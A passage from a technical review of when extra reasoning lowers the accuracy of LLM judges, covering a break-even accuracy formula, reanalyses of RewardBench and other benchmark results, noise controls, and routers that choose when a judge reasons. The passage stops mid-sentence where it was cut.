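# When Extra Reasoning Makes AI Judges Less Accurate: Task Difficulty, Confidence and Other Predictors

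## What makes extra reasoning by an AI judge harmful

An LLM judge is a language model that grades what other language models write. It reads a question with one or two answers and returns a verdict. Developers use judges to rank models on public leaderboards, compare successive versions of a model, and supply the reward signal for training other models when human grading would be too slow or too costly. Many judges can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A judge's fast verdict is the one it gives with no reasoning or almost none. Its reasoned verdict is the one it gives on the same item after writing out its reasoning, and the reasoning trace is the text of that reasoning.

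Reasoned verdicts are usually more accurate than fast ones. On some items, though, the fast verdict is right and the reasoned verdict is wrong. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes how this can happen when the reasoning brings in irrelevant considerations. Such cases matter in practice only if they are frequent enough to outweigh the mistakes that reasoning corrects. To check this, an experimenter needs a definition of harm that makes the cases countable.

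### Three verdict formats

A judge may mark a single answer right or wrong, give it a score, or compare two answers and pick the better one. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn prompts, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts), it compares each candidate's answer with that of a fixed reference model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used all three benchmarks and let the judges declare a tie in the comparisons. One of the datasets in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) has labels with three levels, a format between a right-or-wrong mark and a score.

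Counting harm requires a rule for when a verdict is right. In pairwise choice, a verdict is right if it matches the dataset's label for the better answer, provided that label is trustworthy. A judge that guesses will be right half the time. With scores, the experimenter has to choose a rule. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses exact match with a human label. Another option is to have the judge score both answers and treat the higher-scored one as its choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses this method to test whether a judge's scores agree with its own head-to-head preferences. The two formats can give different results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that forced choices can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality. A judge that must answer A or B will pick one even when it would have scored the two answers alike.

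### Turning the reasoning up and down

The simplest way to vary how much a judge reasons is to change the prompt, asking either for an explanation followed by a verdict or for the verdict alone. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, most judges became less consistent when they had to give the verdict alone, although some of the strongest stayed as consistent or even improved on the harder of two test sets.

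Newer models have built-in controls over how much they reason. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, can run in a thinking or a non-thinking mode on the same prompt, which makes it convenient for this kind of experiment. Other models have an effort setting or a cap on the number of tokens (word fragments) used for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's minimum cap is 128 tokens, which is about as close to a fast verdict as that judge gets, and Ayyagari used that setting in two pilot studies. An experimenter can also interrupt a reasoning trace partway through and force the model to answer at that point.

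"Extra reasoning" can mean adding reasoning where there was none or extending reasoning that was already there, and the two changes can have very different effects. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested the model Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 stopping problems, in which it had to accept or continue, and measured regret, the value lost compared with the best decision. Low-effort thinking cut regret by 0.21 compared with no thinking. Medium effort then changed it by 0.004 and high effort by another 0.006, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The model was not acting as a judge in these problems, but the results show why a study that finds no effect from longer reasoning should not be taken as evidence that reasoning itself has no effect.

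### Verbose and harmful overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" in two senses. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it both to redundant reasoning and to the drop in accuracy that can follow when reasoning runs too long. The survey's examples include models that write tens or hundreds of times as much text as a non-reasoning model on a trivial problem, for a marginal gain. The extra text wastes time and money, but the answer is still correct.

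Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish harmful overthinking from verbose overthinking. They let a model finish its reasoning and split the trace at line breaks into N steps. They then cut the trace before the first step and after every step. At each cut they append a fixed phrase announcing that the answer has just become clear, and the model has to complete it with a final answer. Let z(i) be 1 if the answer forced after step i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let τ be the smallest i for which z(i) = 1. Everything the model writes after step τ is overthinking. It is verbose if the answer at the end of the full trace is still correct, z(N) = 1, and harmful if that answer is wrong, z(N) = 0. The harmful-overthinking rate, H, is the share of all items on which the model's answer is correct at some cut but wrong at the end of the trace.

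In their main experiments, Caldarella and colleagues tested multimodal models on six benchmarks of questions about images, diagrams and mathematics. Stopping each reasoning trace at the first point where the model's answer was correct would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average, compared with letting the models finish. Many questions needed no written reasoning. Once a model had reached a correct answer, the probability that its answer was still correct dropped quickly with further steps and levelled off at around 0.2 after roughly 100 steps. The researchers also had another model classify 4,842 harmful traces by the kind of error that spoiled them. For every combination of model and benchmark, the most common kind was either misreading the image or faulty logic, never miscalculation.

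A simple stopping rule, which ended the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row, cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1. However, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and H rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. The rule reduced verbose overthinking but made harmful overthinking slightly worse, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

For judges, however, H is an awkward measure because it counts only losses, and measures them against an ideal stopping point that nobody can locate without knowing the right answer. The language-only results show how this could mislead. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen3 scored 37.0% without reasoning, 55.8% with full reasoning and 77.9% at the ideal stopping point. H was 22.1%, so more than a fifth of the traces reached a correct answer but ended on a wrong one, yet reasoning still added almost 19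 points overall.

A trace also gets credit for any correct answer it passes through, even by accident. Caldarella and colleagues reply that accidental correct answers should be more common in multiple-choice questions, whereas the harmful rate was higher for free-form ones (24% of solved items against 11%). This is a reasonable defence of their results, though free-form questions may differ in other ways. It does not extend to pairwise judges, which choose between only two answers, so a trace that leaned towards the right answer for a single step and ended on the wrong one would count as harmful.

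A better test for judges compares the complete verdict given quickly with the complete verdict given after reasoning, and counts both gains and losses. Reasoning is harmful on a given kind of item when it worsens more verdicts than it corrects. Extra reasoning that leaves the verdict unchanged is verbose but not harmful.

### The four outcomes and the break-even accuracy

Each item then has one of four outcomes: both verdicts are right, both are wrong, reasoning corrects the verdict (the fast one is wrong and the reasoned one right), or reasoning degrades it (the reverse). *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four-way split for self-correction, where a model revises its own first answer. A judge that reasons from scratch never sees its fast verdict, so the process is different, but the same four outcomes apply.

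Let a be the share of items on which the fast verdict is right. Let c be the share of wrong fast verdicts that reasoning corrects, and d the share of right fast verdicts that it degrades. The accuracy of the reasoned verdicts has two parts: right verdicts that survive, a(1 − d), and wrong verdicts that reasoning corrects, (1 − a)c. Subtracting the fast accuracy a leaves the net effect of reasoning:

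a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c − a = (1 − a)c − ad

This is negative when ad is larger than (1 − a)c. Moving the terms that contain a to one side gives a(c + d) > c, so reasoning lowers accuracy when

a > c / (c + d)

The quantity on the right is the break-even accuracy. If reasoning corrects half of a judge's wrong verdicts and spoils one in twenty of its right ones, the break-even accuracy is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%. A judge whose fast verdicts are right 95% of the time would therefore do worse by reasoning. Reasoning is ten times as likely to correct a given wrong verdict as to spoil a given right one, but this judge has 19 times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

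In the self-correction results of Yang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 33.8% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and spoiled 4.4% of its right ones. At those rates, the break-even, the starting accuracy at which gains and losses cancel out, is about 88%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% and spoiled 3.2%, which also gives a break-even of about 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below the break-even and rose from 81.3% to 84.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo started above it and fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy because of its higher starting point, even though it was less likely to spoil a right answer.

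The two rates have several names. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls them correction and corruption, and notes that Liu and Meng independently defined the same pair that year. The break-even value also applies to repeated revision. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), if a model repeatedly revises its answer to a question, with the same two probabilities in each round, its chance of being right settles at c / (c + d). Revising therefore helps a model that starts below that level and hurts one that starts above it.

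The formula is exact for any group of items on which someone has measured a, c and d, because it is an accounting identity. It is much less reliable for predicting the result on a new group, since c and d are averages that can change with the items. Net harm is more likely on the kinds of items where a judge is very accurate, so researchers look for it on easy items or use the judge's own confidence to estimate its accuracy. Even when a is high, c and d for the same items are needed to determine whether extra reasoning does net harm.

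### Qwen3 on RewardBench

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to apply the formula to real judges. The study tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is labeled. The pairs fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (pairs with subtler differences), Safety and Reasoning. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without thinking, using the same prompt.

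The paper mostly supports reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points for 1.82 times the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt, without thinking, raised it by 4.5 points for 8.16 times the computation. When the researchers changed the order of the answers, padded the worse answer with words or claimed that most people preferred one of them, the judge's verdicts were consistent about 91% of the time with thinking and about 85% without it. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.57% to 84.45%. However, the smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with or without thinking, which is worse than guessing. On Safety, the largest model reached 95.34% with a written rubric, compared with 87.70% with thinking.

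Jayarao and colleagues also report how the fast verdicts and the reasoned verdicts overlap in each category. In Chat, both were right on 93.43% of items and both were wrong on 2.10%. Reasoning changed a right verdict to a wrong one on 1.82% of items and a wrong verdict to a right one on 2.66%. The fast verdicts were therefore right on 93.43 + 1.82 = 95.25% of items and wrong on 2.10 + 2.66 = 4.76%. Reasoning corrected 2.66 / 4.76 = 55.9% of the wrong fast verdicts (c) and degraded 1.82 / 95.25 = 1.9% of the right ones (d). The same arithmetic for all four categories gives the following.

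| Category | Fast accuracy (a) | Corrected, % of all items | Degraded, % of all items | c | d | Break-even accuracy | Net effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.25% | 2.66 | 1.82 | 55.9% | 1.9% | 96.7% | +0.84 |
| Chat Hard | 60.22% | 22.53 | 3.96 | 56.6% | 6.6% | 89.6% | +18.57 |
| Safety | 84.24% | 6.15 | 2.70 | 39.0% | 3.2% | 92.4% | +3.45 |
| Reasoning | 81.57% | 16.58 | 1.72 | 89.9% | 2.1% | 97.7% | +14.86 |

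The overlap figures are not labelled with a model size, but they fit only the 4-billion-parameter judge. Adding the "both right" and "corrected" shares gives reasoned accuracies of 96.09% in Chat, 78.79% in Chat Hard and 87.69% in Safety, and the paper's main results for that model are 96.09%, 78.78% and 87.70%. The fast accuracies also match to within 0.15 points in these three categories, but in Reasoning the overlap figures imply 81.57%, while the main results give 77.06%. Answers in the wrong format cannot explain this gap, because they made up less than 1% of the judge's output. The gain in Reasoning is large either way, at about 15 points by the overlap figures and 19 by the main results, but the mismatch makes that row of the table less reliable than the rest.

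Reasoning does no net harm in any of the four categories. Chat comes closest, with a fast accuracy less than two points below its break-even. It differs from Chat Hard mostly in the number of wrong verdicts to correct, which was about eight times as high in Chat Hard. Reasoning corrects almost the same fraction of them in both categories (c is 56% in one and 57% in the other). If a judge with the Chat rates had a fast accuracy of 98%, reasoning would lower its accuracy by about three quarters of a point, though those rates might not hold for such a judge.

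The gain in Chat is also too small to be reliable. RewardBench has 358 Chat pairs, or 716 verdicts when each pair is judged in both orders, and the published percentages are consistent with 19 corrected and 13 degraded verdicts. A fair coin tossed 32 times would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. In the multilingual test, which used a 20% sample, average Chat accuracy was practically the same with thinking (93.85%) as without it (93.95%). It is hard to tell from these data whether reasoning helps this judge, hurts it or has no effect on easy conversational pairs.

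### Selected items and noisy verdicts

An experiment can make reasoning look harmful through its selection of items. If a researcher studies only items on which the fast verdict was right, there are no errors for reasoning to correct, so every change of verdict is a loss. In that case a = 1 and the net effect is −d, which is never positive. In the Reasoning category of RewardBench, thinking gained the Qwen3 judge roughly 15 points or more. An experimenter who kept only the items with right fast verdicts would have found a loss of 2.1%, while keeping only those with wrong ones would have shown a gain of nearly 90%.

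Researchers can select for cases of harm without noticing, for example by building a test set from items the judge is already known to handle well, or by inferring a general tendency from spoiled verdicts alone. Reporting how many verdicts got worse and how many got better avoids this mistake. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports both counts for five models that revised their own answers to materials science questions. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better, and accuracy fell by 2.1%, with the largest loss on easy questions. This is net harm, but in question answering rather than judging.

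The harder problem is noise, meaning that a judge can return different verdicts on the same item with the same settings. Ayyagari had four judges, two of them successive versions of Claude Sonnet, judge every item ten times with the model version fixed and the temperature (which controls randomness in a model's output) at zero. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, between 0.13% and 9.7% of pairwise verdicts changed from one run to another, counting a switch to or from a tie as a change. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the changes were concentrated in a minority of items, where about 40% of repeat runs disagreed.

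Even if reasoning has no effect, some verdicts will change between a fast run and a reasoned run, and some of those changes will look like degradation. If the judge is right on an item with probability p each time, two independent runs will go from right to wrong with probability p(1 − p), and from wrong to right with the same probability. Noise therefore inflates both c and d, but it produces equal numbers of corrected and degraded verdicts on average, so it cancels out of the net effect. If a second fast run replaces the reasoned run, the break-even accuracy equals a, because the second run is neither better nor worse than the first.

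Combined with selection, this is enough to make reasoning look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose a judge is right nine times in ten on every item, and we keep only the items it got right on one run. A second run will get about a tenth of them wrong, even without reasoning. If the second run does include reasoning, those errors will look as if reasoning caused them.

Measuring the harm from extra reasoning requires a control in which the judge repeats the fast verdict. Some correct verdicts may turn wrong in the repeat too, and only degradation above that rate can be attributed to reasoning. One repeat may not be enough to classify single items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability, so a single fast run is weak evidence that the judge reliably gets an item right.

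Jayarao and colleagues did not publish results from simply repeating a run, and they sampled at temperatures of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, where noise is likely to be greater than at zero. Their figures still allow a rough check on how much noise could explain. In Chat, the fast and reasoned verdicts differed on about 4.5% of items, which is within the range that Ayyagari's judges produced by repetition alone. In Chat Hard, they differed on more than 26%, and corrections outnumbered degradations by more than five to one, an imbalance that noise cannot explain. The researchers also tried combining several fast verdicts on each item, at three times the computation. This raised accuracy in Chat to 96.09%, the same as with thinking, but in Chat Hard it reached only 61.73%, against 78.78% with thinking. The benefit of reasoning on the harder pairs therefore seems real. However, degraded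 verdicts made up only between 1.7% and 4% of items in each category, few enough that noise could account for most or even all of them.

The repeat measures only noise, because a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* gives the example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first. It would give the same verdict on every repeat, but its verdicts would be useless. Showing the judge each pair in both orders, as Jayarao and colleagues did, guards against this particular bias.

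Verdicts that a program cannot read cause a similar problem. If a missing or malformed verdict counts as wrong, a change in formatting looks like a change in judgment. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that, in self-correction, answers the software had failed to extract explained essentially all of a reversal from apparent harm to apparent benefit. The same error can affect studies of judges. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its minimal thinking budget returned unreadable verdicts about 24% of the time, until a fixed output format nearly eliminated them. The smallest Qwen3 judge broke the format on 7.5% of Reasoning items without thinking and on 13.9% with it. Experimenters who compare fast and reasoned verdicts should therefore count unreadable ones separately and calculate c and d only from items where both verdicts are readable.

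## Easy and hard items

Reasoning does net harm only where the accuracy of a judge's fast verdicts exceeds the break-even accuracy, so easy items are a sensible place to look for harm. But researchers use "easy" and "hard" in several senses, and an item can be easy in one sense and hard in another.

### Three kinds of difficulty

A question can be hard to answer, a given answer can be hard to check, and a given judge can need a lot of reasoning to reach the right verdict. These kinds of difficulty don't always occur together. For example, most people would need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If the rival answer is 83 × 93, a judge can reject it from the last digit alone, because the product ends in 9 instead of 1.

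Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to name a four-digit number that is not prime, such as 8,000. But if a model answers 8,051, the judge has to find the factors itself, which is much harder.

How much reasoning a judge needs depends on the judge as well as the item. A model that has memorised the factors of 8,051 can mark an answer correctly straight away. Other items are hard but can't be solved by reasoning. One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and a model that never learned the name cannot deduce it. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking, and found that thinking brought negligible benefit on tasks of recalling or locating facts, however difficult the task was. They conclude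 that the need for long reasoning depends on how many steps a problem takes, which they call its reasoning workload, rather than on its overall complexity.

Benchmarks often link how hard a question is to answer with how hard its answers are to judge. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built the 350 answer pairs in *JudgeBench* on the premise that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and they kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, both from GPT-4o, so a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing when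 it judged these pairs.

The premise fails for the factoring question. It is more plausible for exam questions, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. JudgeBench's questions are hard to answer and its wrong answers are hard to spot, so a result on JudgeBench alone cannot show which kind of difficulty caused it. The quality gap between the two answers also matters, and the next section covers it.

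The amount of reasoning a judge needs is the most relevant kind of difficulty here, and the hardest to measure. An experimenter cannot label an item easy based on the fast verdict being tested, because of the selection problem described earlier. The label has to come from another source, such as the problem's school grade, other judges' error rates or a separate set of fast runs.

### Why easy items leave little to gain

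Suppose that reasoning corrects half of a judge's wrong fast verdicts (c = 0.5) and degrades 3% of its right ones (d = 0.03), however easy or hard the items are. On 1,000 items where the fast verdict is right 60% of the time, reasoning corrects 200 verdicts and degrades 18. At a fast accuracy of 90%, it corrects 50 and degrades 27. At 98%, it corrects 10 and degrades about 29, a net loss of 19. The risk to each right verdict is the same in all three cases, but at 98% there are few errors left to correct.

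Dividing the net effect, (1 − a)c − ad, by the share of wrong fast verdicts, 1 − a, gives the net share of errors that reasoning removes:

c − d × a / (1 − a)

The odds that a fast verdict is right, a / (1 − a), rise from 1.5 when accuracy a is 60% to 49 when it is 98%.

The most questionable assumption is that d is constant, because reasoning may overturn fewer correct verdicts on easy items. In Jayarao and colleagues' RewardBench results, reasoning turned 1.9% of correct fast verdicts wrong in Chat and 6.6% in Chat Hard. If the rate in Chat had also been 6.6%, reasoning would have lowered the judge's accuracy there by about 3.6 points instead of raising it by 0.8. Whether reasoning reduces accuracy on easy items therefore depends on how quickly d falls as accuracy rises.

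Zhang and colleagues report figures that show both effects, though for solving problems rather than judging answers. They tested the largest Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters) on school mathematics from grades 1 to 5, on the harder GSM8K problems, and on date calculations at five levels of difficulty. The last two columns below are calculated from their accuracies.

| Problems | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain, points | Net share of errors removed |
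|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 2.6 | 100% |
| Maths, grade 2 | 92.9% | 95.9% | 2.9 | 42% |
| Maths, grade 3 | 89.0% | 96.8% | 7.8 | 70% |
| Maths, grade 4 | 83.4% | 93.4% | 10.0 | 60% |
| Maths, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 14.4 | 60% |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 16.8 | 66% |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 3.5 | 86% |
| Dates, level 2 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 2.1 | 47% |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 20.3 | 30% |
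| Dates, level 4 | 14.6% | 47.8% | 33.1 | 39% |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 36.7 | 40% |

In mathematics, the gain from thinking more than doubles between grade 3 and GSM8K because there are more errors to remove. The share of errors removed stays between 60% and 70%. At grade 1, the model got everything right with thinking, so thinking did not turn any right answers into wrong ones, though the model wrote about seven times as many words for a gain of 2.6 points.

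### Which domains gain from reasoning

The most direct evidence on judges comes from *Reasoning Is Not Free*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers ran three Qwen3 judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in thinking and non-thinking mode. The judges compared pairs of answers from the benchmarks JudgeBench (a 620-pair version), RewardBench and RewardBench 2, a newer set that adds domains such as factuality and precise instruction following. The researchers asked for an explanation before the verdict in both modes, but only a short one in non-thinking mode, so the experiment compares a little reasoning with a lot.

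Reasoning produced the largest gains relative to the extra computation in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. These judges had no reference answer. When judges are given one, the result for mathematics can reverse (see the section on checkable answers).

The paper plots the change in accuracy for each domain but does not tabulate it, and some domains are small enough for chance to matter. Suppose the two modes disagree on a fifth of JudgeBench's 308 knowledge pairs. If either mode were equally likely to be right in each of those 62 disagreements, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A loss of a point or two in one domain for one judge is therefore weak evidence of harm. The largest gains are more convincing because they occur in the same kinds of domain on all three benchmarks.

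The paper describes the losses as a problem with simpler evaluations. That may be true of safety, where a judge often has only to notice that one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, but it is not true of the knowledge pairs in JudgeBench. These come from hard college-level exam questions with up to ten options in fields such as physics, chemistry and law, and Tan and colleagues chose pairs that a strong model got wrong some of the time. A judge's fast answers should therefore leave plenty of errors to correct. If reasoning gains little there, the likely reason is a low correction rate, because more steps do not supply a missing fact. Small gains in safety and knowledge can thus have different causes, and the argument about easy items applies only to items with high fast accuracy.

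The researchers also read individual cases and found three patterns. One is that reasoning helps when the verdict requires explicit verification. In one JudgeBench problem, the judge had to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. In its fast verdict, the judge favoured the more detailed answer, which missed one of the two sevens in 49. The judge reached the right verdict when it reasoned, because it did the calculation, 7 + 1 = 8, and found the mistake.

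Reasoning is redundant when the better answer is obvious. In one example, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge picked the right one both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can make a verdict worse when it widens the scope of the evaluation too far. The paper's example is a medical exam question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge's fast verdict was right, but for a poor reason. The judge counted three of the options as correct and picked the answer that settled on only one. When it reasoned at length, it concluded that a different option was correct and picked the wrong answer.

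This case fits poorly with the idea that overthinking spoils verdicts on easy items. The judge lacked the relevant medical knowledge in both modes. Its fast verdict was closer to a lucky guess, and the longer reasoning replaced that guess with a verdict based on a medical error. One case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that some of the verdicts made worse by extra reasoning come from hard items.

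Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of all three judges, from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. By the formula above, it removed a net 28%, 25% and 32% of their errors. Any harm is confined to particular groups of items, so it matters whether anyone can recognise those groups before the judge starts to reason.

### Predicting the benefit from the item

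*Reasoning Is Not Free* tests this with a router, a small program that decides for each item whether the judge should reason. The researchers converted each question and its two answers into numerical representations, and trained a small neural network to make the decision from them. The training set had 40,000 answer pairs, half general and half about mathematics or code. For each pair, the researchers had recorded whether the judge was right with and without reasoning, and how many tokens it used each way.

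The router, which they call RACER, maximises the expected share of right verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget C. Cost is measured in multiples of a fast verdict. The constraint brings in a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on computation. Leaving aside some technical refinements, the best policy for a pair is to reason when

p(reasoned) − p(fast) > λ × (extra cost of reasoning)

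where p is the probability that the verdict is right. On a tight budget, λ is high and the router skips reasoning even where it would help a little. As the budget loosens, λ falls towards zero, and the router should skip only the pairs on which it expects reasoning to be useless or harmful.

The researchers also give extra weight to the training pairs on which the router does worst or uses the most compute, in case future data contain more of them. They tested this by training a router on safety questions and then applying it to other pairs on which reasoning takes more compute. The version that gave extra weight to compute-heavy pairs stayed within its compute budget but lost some accuracy, while the version without the weighting risked exceeding the budget.

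On pairs like those in the training set, the router was at least as accurate as always reasoning, and often more accurate, while using about half the compute. It also beat a random router that used reasoning equally often. On the three benchmarks excluded from training, it still did better than random routing.

In a second model family, the fast judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reasoning judge was a Llama model of the same size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Always using the fast judge gave 67.3% accuracy, and always using the reasoning judge gave 79.9% at 4.12 times the cost. A random router's accuracy lies on a straight line between those two values, so its position on that line shows how often both routers used the reasoning judge. That rate makes it possible to calculate the average effect of reasoning on the pairs the trained router sent to the reasoning judge and on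 those it sent to the fast judge.

| Budget | Pairs selected for reasoning | Trained router | Random router | Effect on selected pairs, points | Effect on the rest, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45% | 79.4% | 73.0% | +26.7 | +1.0 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 80.4% | 75.0% | +21.5 | −1.2 |
| 3.0 | 69% | 80.9% | 76.1% | +19.5 | −3.1 |
| 3.5 | 77% | 80.8% | 77.0% | +17.6 | −3.8 |

On the tightest budget, the router selected the 45% of pairs on which reasoning added nearly 27 points and left out pairs on which it added about one point. The benefit of reasoning can therefore largely be predicted from an item's text.

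The last column also gives some evidence that reasoning can do harm. A router can be more accurate than always reasoning only if the fast verdicts are right more often on the pairs it does not send for reasoning. At the largest budget, the router left about 23% of pairs to the fast judge, and the reasoning judge did nearly four points worse on those pairs. If the difference is real, reasoning does net harm on a recognisable kind of item.

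The Llama result calls for caution because the two judges are separately trained models, so the loss may reflect differences other than the amount of reasoning. The router's lead over always reasoning is also less than one point, and this pair's results have no error margins. The Qwen3 result avoids the first problem because each judge is one model in two modes. The router often beat always reasoning there too, on both training pairs and in-distribution test pairs. It had never seen the test pairs, so it cannot have learned the chance errors in their verdicts.

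Even so, the router gives little information about individual degraded verdicts. It may skip reasoning because reasoning would degrade the verdict, would change nothing, or would help too little to justify the extra computation, and its decision does not show which reason applies. Most skipped items could belong to the last two groups. The router may also respond to topic more than difficulty. A rule that uses reasoning only for mathematics and code might do nearly as well, but the researchers did not report such a baseline. They did test a simple router that looks up similar past items. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 84.1% accuracy, against 85.8% for RACER, which used somewhat more computation. Much of what is predictable may therefore come from resemblance to familiar kinds of items.

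Asking the Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason about a pair did not work, because judges of every size answered yes more than 99% of the time.

### Reasoning about easy translations

Translation is a different kind of test because the judge scores one answer at a time. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models overthink simpler instances. The researchers tested four of these models, from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 down to a 7-billion-parameter model, on translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. The translations came from about 20 systems for each language pair. The judge listed the errors in a translation and rated their severity. A fixed rule then set the score by deducting 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and usually 1 for a minor one.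 The researchers compared these scores with those of human experts.

The researchers' evidence of overthinking concerns length. The median number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same at every level of difficulty, so the judges reasoned for about as long on simple translations as on hard ones. This is verbose overthinking, but the researchers do not report that accuracy fell on the simple translations. Where the human score was very high or very low, the judge's scores that agreed with the human ones had taken more reasoning than those that disagreed, which is the opposite of what we would expect from harmful overthinking. The researchers' difficulty scale also seems to follow the human score, which measures how good a translation is and may have little to do with how hard it is to check.

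Other results in the study come closer to showing harm from reasoning. Reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts in nearly half of the comparisons. However, the paired models were again trained separately, and the comparisons do not distinguish easy translations from hard ones. The judges also kept finding errors in translations that the human experts considered error-free. This suggests one way reasoning could hurt on easy items. A judge whose task is to look for errors may find imaginary ones if it looks for long enough. Zhan and colleagues did not compare fast and reasoned verdicts on those translations, so the idea remains untested.

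The researchers trained three of the judges to reason briefly, using 11,960 examples that imitate how human experts annotate errors. This cut the reasoning by a factor of about 35. Average agreement with the human experts rose from 68.3 to 72.2 for a 32-billion-parameter judge and from 61.1 to 69.8 for the smallest. The whole improvement can't be credited to shorter reasoning, because the same training also taught the judges how human experts score. The study supports the view that most of these judges' reasoning was unnecessary, but it does not show that the extra reasoning made them less accurate on easy items.

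### Items beyond the judge's knowledge or skill

Reasoning might also do harm on the hardest items, where the judge lacks what it needs to reach the right verdict. Harm would then follow a U-shape, with the most on the easiest and hardest items. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that thinking is valuable in problem solving only in a "narrow middle ground", because trivial tasks do not need it and some tasks exceed the model's capacity.

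Their results for date calculations do not support this. The hardest levels involve counting days over long periods and handling leap years. Accuracy with thinking falls from 97.6% at level 2 to 45.4% at level 5, while accuracy without thinking falls much further, from 95.5% to 8.7%. The gain from thinking keeps growing, although thinking removes a smaller share of the errors than it did on the easy levels. A model can get at least some long date calculations right by working through them step by step, even when it has almost no chance of giving the right answer immediately.

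Extra reasoning, however, cannot supply a fact the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. At its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

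Switching reasoning on, as opposed to extending it, often did help. GPT-5 went from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts. Part of the FRAMES gain came from answering more questions, since GPT-5 had declined about 75% of them when it barely reasoned. Two small Qwen3 models stayed near the bottom on SimpleQA. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 3.8% to 3.3% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 4.0% to 3.4%, but a loss of four or five right answers out of 800 is too small to count as harm.

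Zhao and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing compute-limited questions, where the model has the information but does not make full use of it without reasoning, from information-limited questions, where the information is weak or absent. They tested the distinction by giving GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. More reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model had the tool, but accuracy did not change when it lacked the tool, even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens.

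The share of questions with wrong answers did rise in several models, by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, however, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA came from questions it had previously declined to answer, and longer reasoning seldom turned a right answer into a wrong one. Most of this apparent harm on hard items therefore cannot carry over to a judge that must choose between A and B, since such a judge cannot decline to answer. A judge that may declare a tie could be open to the same effect.

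The researchers also give a theoretical limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question, and R the answer the model gives after any amount of reasoning. The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much R reveals about A. Since the reasoning draws only on the trained model, I(A; R) cannot exceed the information about A that the model already holds, which we can call I(A; model). If there are m equally likely candidate answers, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

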